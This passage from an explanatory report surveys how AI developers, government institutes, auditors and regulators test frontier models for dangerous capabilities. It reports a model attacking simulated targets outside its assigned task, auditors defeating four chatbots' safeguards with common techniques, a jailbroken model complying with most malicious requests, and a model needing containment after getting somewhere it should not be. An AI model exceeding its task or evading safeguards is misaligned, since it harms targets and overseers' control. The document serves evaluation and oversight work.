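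Meta has also made one change in the opposite direction. It now considers only catastrophes that people could not already bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Its hacking scenarios likewise compare a model with a world that has no frontier AI, so a rival's reckless release doesn't make Meta's next model look safer. Meta still compares each model with similar ones, as it did with Code World Model, but it now also has a steadier baseline.

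Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, whether or not the weights are open. Each report should cover how hard the testers tried, how much time they had, what access outside evaluators got, and how the company's internal process led to a recommendation to release. Such a report would include much of what the Code World Model report lacked. Meta promises only to publish in "a timely manner", so there could be another three-week wait.

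The best evidence that Meta will hold a model back comes from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself, though his account may be accurate. To judge whether the new framework caused the delay, an outsider would need to know which test raised the concern, which of the two executives acted on it, and what Meta changed before going ahead.

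## Government institutes as testers

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These bodies employ specialists whom a small developer would struggle to hire. If they tested every important model before release, a developer might not need its own testers.

### What the two institutes can do

In 2023, the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, inside its science and technology department. The institute does research and testing but is not a regulator. No law requires developers to give it their models, so it depends on their cooperation.

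The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

Neither government gave its institute the power to block a release. A bad result might still reach officials with more power, such as those at the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But that order came after Anthropic had released the model, and a developer can hardly plan its testing around the chance that the government will intervene.

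The terms of access also depend on the developer. According to The Next Web, the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and found that the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task.

Both institutes concentrate on models that are near the frontier or in wide use, so the developers most likely to get an official test often already employ specialists. A small developer can't count on getting an official test.

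### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK institute published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model and decided against a general release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote that the institute had early access and could compare Mythos with earlier models because it had run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025. But these tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would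 take a human 20 hours.

Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the institute showed that Mythos could do this but not how reliably. Reliability matters less to an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

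1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the owner. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it network access.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who paid for more computing power would probably get further than these results show.

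Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the network, so the institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, which the institute tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

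The rise from three to six could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

The institute's forecasts quickly became outdated. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend. A developer that relied on one official test a year would have an outdated result for most of the year.

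The institute designed and ran these tests, while Anthropic still decided whether to release the model. The institute didn't describe any effect of the tests on that decision. Its April report also left out how long the institute had the model and which safeguards were active, so the institute would lose marks under STREAM, as the companies did.

The institute used the results to warn organisations in general, advising them to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. A government body is well placed to do this because it is likely to have more influence than a developer's own safety team over how hospitals and town councils run their computers.

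### Tests after the weights are public

Once an open-weight model is released, officials can download and test it without an invitation from the developer, but by then it is too late for the results to affect the release.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the frontier. A model at that level could still be dangerous, because by August 2025, eight months earlier, Anthropic and Google had both released models with extra safeguards in case they contained hazardous knowledge about weapons. Because V4 Pro's weights are open, users can train away its refusals. The eight months are an average over many abilities, so V4 Pro may be weaker in virology than those models were, but its virology knowledge should be tested.

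CAISI published an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

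That gap is too large to dismiss, although it concerns refusals and not knowledge. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and its report covered market share and censorship as well as security. But anyone who doubts the result can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the test, which isn't possible with a closed model.

CAISI has also evaluated models from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi. In July 2026 the UK institute studied two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. These studies can serve as a warning to users and a baseline for other developers.

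### Nothing published and nothing done

DeepSeek's 2025 Nature paper on R1 came with tests of whether the model gave harmful answers, including under jailbreaks. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 described automated attempts to get the model to break its rules. These tests checked whether the models would refuse harmful requests, not whether they had dangerous capabilities.

The companies may have done more testing than they published. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks", including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but had not released the results. If that is true, anyone who relied only on public reports would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had never tested for dangerous capabilities.

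DeepSeek shouldn't get much credit for tests that nobody outside the company can examine, and its capability testing is best described as unknown. Outsiders also know little about who does this work at either company or whether any of those people could delay a release.

Reflection, a competitor of Moonshot, provided some of the missing results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 by publishing the model's biology scores and refusal rate when it tested Beam. Publishing a model's weights at least lets others run the tests that its developer skipped or did not publish.

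### The audit of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested finished products without telling the companies. In spring 2026 its staff tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan physical attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four supplied information that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours. Each service's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

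GAO's testing is useful evidence about safeguards, because customers use products with the filters on, but it doesn't measure uplift. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to make the plans. GAO said the services condensed weeks or months of work into hours, but it had no second team working without AI to show how much time the services saved.

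GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's trials were too few for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to rank the services. Even so, a safeguard that a small team of auditors can defeat in a day needs strengthening. The companies' own testers could have run much the same exercise before launch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside test shows what a model did in that test, but not how the developer responded to the result. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators at their companies, so that outsiders could observe the response too. Anthropic explained in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release, and question the staff.

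Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and the companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They are right, because Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract by publishing something damaging.

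In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, which takes no payment for its assessments. The table lists the arrangements so far. Its entries on Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and those on OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

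| Evaluator | Host | Arrangement | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware and office space | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Early stage, with more limited access | Model tests, including adversarial ones |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow review that needs approval to publish | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
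| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
| Transluce | OpenAI | On site for six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internals | Finding faults during training |

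Most of this work concerns whether models misbehave rather than what they could teach a would-be attacker. Only SecureBio is assigned specifically to biological and chemical weapons, and it has Anthropic's lowest tier of access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access once the review is finished. It should, because the CB-2 rulings are close.

METR, an outside group, has already used a company's own evidence to question its ruling. From August to October, it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and staff interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. An Anthropic co-founder said the study was separate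 from the pledge on embedded evaluators, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers can't easily check METR's reasoning, however. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, and METR could at least disclose the redactions and the kinds of evidence they covered.

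OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics quickly noticed that the arrangements fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

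The rules on publishing are better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

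Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge, and he seems to be right. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to what both companies promised. But both companies still choose their own evaluators, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which outsiders work without uniform rules.

### Which jobs can leave the building

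If the county's official surveyors offered to test the crop-circle developer's model, they could write the questions, recruit beginners for the sports-field trial, run the tests and compare the results with other models' results. They would probably do all this better than the developer's engineers. They could also check the company's ruling afterwards, if it showed them the evidence, and warn farmers to watch their wheat.

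As with privately bought tests, the company still has to supply a suitable version of the model, schedule the test early and decide what to do about the result. It also has to tell the institute if the model changes in the meantime, because a newer checkpoint can do things the tested one couldn't.

Containment also needs people inside the company, because an official evaluation just before release would come too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Someone with access to the company's systems has to notice that a model is somewhere it shouldn't be and switch it off, possibly outside working hours.

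## What the law asks of evaluation teams

No European or American rule on advanced AI appears to require developers to have a separate safety team. The European Union's rules come closest, because they cover who may run the tests, how much time testers should have and which executives are responsible for the risks. American state laws mostly require large developers to publish a policy and follow it.

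The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could spread widely and harm public health, safety or society. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Most of it is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* from July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

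The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, so a small developer could well be covered.

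### Who runs the tests, and with what

A signatory's evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the field it is testing. The chapter's examples of suitable backgrounds include a PhD or equivalent experience, three years' work in a relevant field, and having designed a widely used test for the risk. None of these depends on the person's department, so a virologist on the product team would count as much as one in a safety department.

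The team must also have:

- access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning and internal workings;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most of them;
- enough computing power for long runs and repeats;
- engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

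OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, both less than the Code's figure of twenty business days (four weeks). This doesn't prove a breach, because the figure is only an example and a tester with a ready-made question set needs less time than one starting from nothing. But a developer that routinely allows a week should have to explain why that is enough.

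The chapter also requires testers to at least match the skill of the attackers in their threat model when eliciting a model's capabilities, and the suggested methods include further training of the model. Developers must test their safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. An open-weight developer probably could not do this properly without testing an altered copy of the model, and neither Reflection nor Meta reported testing one.

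Signatories send the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three company reports they marked, so this requirement is an improvement for the regulator, but the public gets a summary at most.

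### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators as well as their own testers. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. An ordinary fee for one test probably doesn't create dependence, but a firm that earns much of its income from the developer would have more trouble qualifying.

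Under one exception, a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead alone, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The example given of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering such poor terms that nobody qualified applies.

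The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
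3. There is no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model might be exempt from outside testing for biology but still need it for cyberattacks.

A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know the model well. Its own models automatically meet this requirement, but for another developer's model it needs the parameters and all the other information a full assessment would require. Reflection therefore could not justify Beam simply by comparing its scores with those of a dozen rivals.

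The exemption saves work on models that add nothing new, but risk could creep up from model to model because nothing in the chapter clearly stops an exempt model from becoming the reference for the next one. Two rules give some protection. Developers must include a safety margin, and if a reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or complete the assessment they skipped.

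### Four kinds of responsibility

A signatory must also divide responsibility for risk among people at different levels of the company. The chapter describes one arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be adequate:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- **Risk ownership** belongs to the executives who run research or products, who pass specific duties down to their managers.
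- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to at least one executive who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means checking that the whole process works and reporting to the board. It belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit.

The rule on risk owners is close to Musk's view that the people who build a product should be responsible for its safety. The rule on support and monitoring adds a senior person with no launch of their own to protect, which Musk's version lacked. This role is the closest thing in the chapter to a separate safety team, and a single executive who borrows engineers from other departments could fill it.

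Meta would need another executive to do the monitoring, because its Chief AI Officer also leads model development.

None of the four people automatically gets a veto. The signatory must set measurable risk levels in advance and may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the model again. The signatory still decides what "acceptable" means and who makes the judgement, but it must explain to the AI Office how and why it made the decision.

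### A developer with 40 employees

Suppose the crop-circle developer has 40 employees, no safety unit and a new general-purpose model that took slightly more than 10²⁵ operations to train. It signs the chapter. Crop circles are not a systemic risk, whatever the farmers think, but the company must now assess the four listed risks. It could divide the work like this:

| Job | Who could do it | Could the company buy it? |
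|---|---|---|
| Oversight | One board member | No |
| Risk ownership | Head of research, with a named engineer for each risk | No |
| Support and monitoring | Operations director | Advice only |
| Assurance | The board, in a periodic review | Partly, from an auditor |
| The company's own tests | Three engineers and a virologist on contract | Question sets and specialists |
| Independent tests | An outside evaluator | It must, unless an exception applies |
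| Release decision | Chief executive | No |

One of the engineers has spent three years in computer security, which is enough for the cyber tests. None of the employees knows virology. The chapter doesn't require evaluators to be permanent employees, so a contract virologist should be acceptable. The company will also need people who understand manipulation and loss of control, and it can look for them in the same way.

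EU law generally treats a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A developer that qualifies can use one board member instead of an oversight committee, and the board's own review instead of an internal audit department. It can also shorten its Model Report to suit its size and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The rule for small firms doesn't repeat the ban on the monitoring executive also running research. Even if the head of research may legally do both jobs, the operations director is a better choice for the monitoring role, because the head of research would be monitoring himself.

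The relief reduces the paperwork and management requirements but leaves the testing requirements almost the same. The 40-person company needs the same expertise, access and computing power as Google, and the same outside evaluation. It can save some effort on its safety framework by adapting METR's (2025) free template, which is based on the Code and has sections on evaluation teams and their resources.

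Scheduling may be harder than staffing. If the company advertises for an evaluator for 20 business days and then allows 20 more for testing, it must start at least eight weeks before launch, and it also needs time to act on the results. If the virologist finds in week seven that the model gives dangerous help and the filter misses it, the engineers must fix the filter and test it again, which delays the launch. The operations director can insist on this only if the chief executive agreed beforehand that a bad result would delay the launch.

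After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A later model that is no more dangerous could be exempt from these requirements and from independent testing before launch, so the first covered release is likely to be the most expensive.

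### Signing, and refusing to sign

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which commits it to defining clear responsibilities for risk. It signed about seven months before Musk wrote that safety was everyone's job. xAI could meet that commitment without a safety department, but it would have to specify its risk owners.

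Meta, Reflection and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, and that the AI Act would still bind the company. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed at the start.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still test any model with systemic risk, because the Act requires it. It loses the "legal certainty" that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) says signatories get. A signatory can point to the Code's methods, though signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Meta, which refused, has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

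Developers have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

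The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety. She confirmed that the Commission had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

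A Commission spokesman said on 11 September, in response to a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these rules so far.

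The Commission is also preparing to do more of the checking itself. It is building secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. In *Call for participants*, the office asks for expert advice on evaluators embedded in companies.

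All of this work needs the same rare specialists that developers are trying to hire. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people and copy the faster hiring and higher pay of the UK's AI Security Institute. Without enough specialists, the Office would receive detailed Model Reports that few of its staff could properly challenge. It also receives each report only around launch, sometimes up to 15 business days later, so the report doesn't serve as a request for permission to release the model.

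### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and make sure their staff follow the framework. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results.

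SB 53 requires companies to publish a policy and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test, set a minimum testing time or tester qualifications, or require a named safety officer. If a company now promised to hold back any model above a certain score and released one anyway, as xAI did with its dishonesty limit in 2025, it could face a penalty. The drawback is that making a precise promise becomes riskier than making a vague one.

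New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It required developers to describe their testing in detail and designate senior staff responsible for compliance, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. They removed the bar on release and appear to have removed the requirement for designated senior staff. The amended law mainly requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

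Illinois's SB 315 also appears to let developers choose their own tests and staffing, but it adds yearly audits from 2028. Under the other two laws, outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its own policy, and audits could fix that. They would help less if the policy itself were weak. An auditor could confirm that the crop-circle developer ran all fifty of its questions and still not notice that they were too easy.

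California's AB 1405 deals with registering AI auditors and setting standards for their conduct, and its SB 813 deals with state recognition of independent bodies that verify AI safety. These measures could make it easier for a small company to find a trustworthy tester, but neither is aimed at how a developer staffs its own testing.

The 40-person developer would be exempt from most of the American duties because of its size. The exemption is sensible for paperwork but less so for testing, since a model's knowledge of virology doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

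President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble the Code's provisions on oversight and assurance, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

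## Whether a separate team makes the testing better

Developers are largely free under the law to organise their safety work as they like, so a company has to decide on other grounds whether to have a separate team. Seven developers have arranged the work as follows.

| Company | Form of organisation | Who decides on a release | Outside testers | Hazardous-knowledge results published | Estimated safety staff |
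|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No separate team, according to Musk; unnamed risk owners | Not stated | Yes, unnamed | Yes, with some errors | No separate figure |
| OpenAI | A leader for each field, under a head of safety | Chief executive; the board can reverse | SecureBio, METR, UK and US institutes | Yes, in detail | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | Specialist teams, with another team to criticise their work | Chief executive, after the Responsible Scaling Officer | METR, Frontier Design, UK institute | Yes, in detail | 119 |
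| Google DeepMind | Specialist staff and several councils | Unclear | Yes, some of them paid | Yes, briefly and sometimes late | No separate figure |
| Meta | Preparedness and security teams | Chief AI Officer, probably | Yes, for its flagship model | Yes | No estimate |
| Reflection | A "Safety Team" of unknown size | Not stated | Irregular, Gray Swan | Yes, in detail | No estimate |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Government institutes, after release | Refusal tests only | No estimate |

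Four of the seven companies have not made clear who can approve a release. One of them, Google DeepMind, has many specialists, so employing safety staff evidently doesn't settle who is in charge. A company's structure also doesn't closely predict which test results it publishes. xAI has published biology scores since Grok 4 despite Musk's low opinion of safety departments, while DeepSeek has published only tests of refusals.

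### A count of safety staff

The staff figures come from a Bloomberg Opinion column of March 2026, which Mint also carried. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to provide numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at the four companies, or at most 3.4 per cent. Anthropic had 119 of them. The column gave no breakdown for the other three.

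OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low, but again declined to provide better ones. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties, some of whom may never have been employees. It could easily have missed a virologist whose public profile doesn't mention safety. It also counted people who do different work, such as stopping chatbots from worsening users' mental health, so the number who test for hazardous knowledge must be much smaller than 373.

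A small number of people might still be enough. Meta's report on Code World Model lists four core contributors on chemistry and biology, and a team of four organised the Cambridge laboratory trial. The column itself mentions that about a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize.

Anthropic's objection sounds a little like Musk's view that safety is everyone's job, although Anthropic also has specialist teams and a named officer. If a company spreads safety work across its engineering teams, a search for safety staff will make it look understaffed even if it isn't. The estimate therefore can't be used to compare that arrangement with a separate team.

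### Two sets of grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. It gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Risk assessment, the area closest to testing for hazardous knowledge, covers a company's own capability tests, elicitation, trials with people and outside testing.

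The other set of grades comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI that scored only what companies had written in their safety frameworks. It compared 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18 per cent. A company that copied its rivals' best provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so strict criteria explain only part of the low scores.

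| Company | Index: overall | Index: risk assessment | Frameworks study: overall | Frameworks study: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C or C+ | C+ | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | F | D- | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | not scored | not scored |

The index gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Neither rating covers Reflection.

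The frameworks study scores what companies promise, and it acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it has written. It checks whether a framework describes a role or process, not how well it works. On governance it ranks xAI, whose risk owners are unnamed, above Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, the highest mark of the twelve, when the median was zero. But the mark doesn't reflect that Anthropic had given the job to its own chief science officer. The study also scored an older version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

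The two ratings are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts chose the grades.

### Why the grades can't settle the question

The index is only weak evidence for separate teams, because it compares very few companies. Three companies with specialist safety staff lead it and xAI is near the bottom. Among the five companies that had published a safety framework, xAI ranked last, but a random ordering would also put it last one time in five.

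The leading companies are also large and rich, so they can pay for outside testers, spare the computing power and employ people to write a 150-page system card. A chief executive who worries about biological weapons will probably hire a safety team, allow more time for testing and accept some delays. In that case the team and the good testing would both result from the chief executive's concern, and a company with a less worried chief executive could set up a similar team and still test poorly.

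Raters can also only grade what they can see. The institute admits it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Any unpublished tests at DeepSeek, for example, would earn it no credit.

A more basic problem is that the index gives credit for having a team, so companies with teams can score higher even when the teams achieve nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute, two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got slightly higher grades for their safety frameworks because they had dedicated safety teams, even though neither had published a framework. The reviewers also criticised xAI for lacking a meaningful team.

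Z.ai was the only company to tell the institute how many technical safety staff it had. Ten or more work in its "Safety Center" on preventing jailbreaks and filtering harmful content. Z.ai still got an F for risk assessment. A company can have a safety team that does little or no testing of what its models know.

Following one company through a change would be better evidence than comparing different companies. xAI fell from a D to an F after the leaders of its safety team left, but its grades don't show that its biology tests got worse. xAI also failed to answer the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition, and it received an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Its D- for risk assessment partly reflects missing data on whether its models can automate AI research.

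OpenAI's reorganisation is no easier to interpret. In its answers to the institute, OpenAI listed Preparedness and dangerous-capability evaluations among its safety subteams and projects, under Johannes Heidecke and another leader. Heidecke left in July, the month the institute published its index. In early August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, and later that month it disputed the report that it had disbanded Preparedness. The slowdown is poor evidence about the effect of team structure because it came so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

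### The case for a separate team

The most practical reason for a separate team is that the right experts are scarce. Suppose the crop-circle developer has six product teams and one surveyor. If she joins one of those teams, the other five will write their own questions, and some will be easy enough for a bluffer to answer. In a central team, she can write one good set, use it on every model and notice when a score looks odd. An expert in that role at xAI might have caught the sentence about genetic cloning that the company copied into the Grok 4.20 model card, where it was no longer true.

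However, this is an argument for having experts, who don't have to work in a separate team. Reflection got much of its expertise from outside firms. Its weakest test, the trial with twenty novices, had too few people and no internet-only group, faults that a statistician in any department could have pointed out.

A separate team might also protect testing time, since its members have no product to finish. But OpenAI had a Preparedness team in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes got less than a week for their tests. More recently, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. If somebody else controls the launch date, a safety team needs a rule or an ally to get more time.

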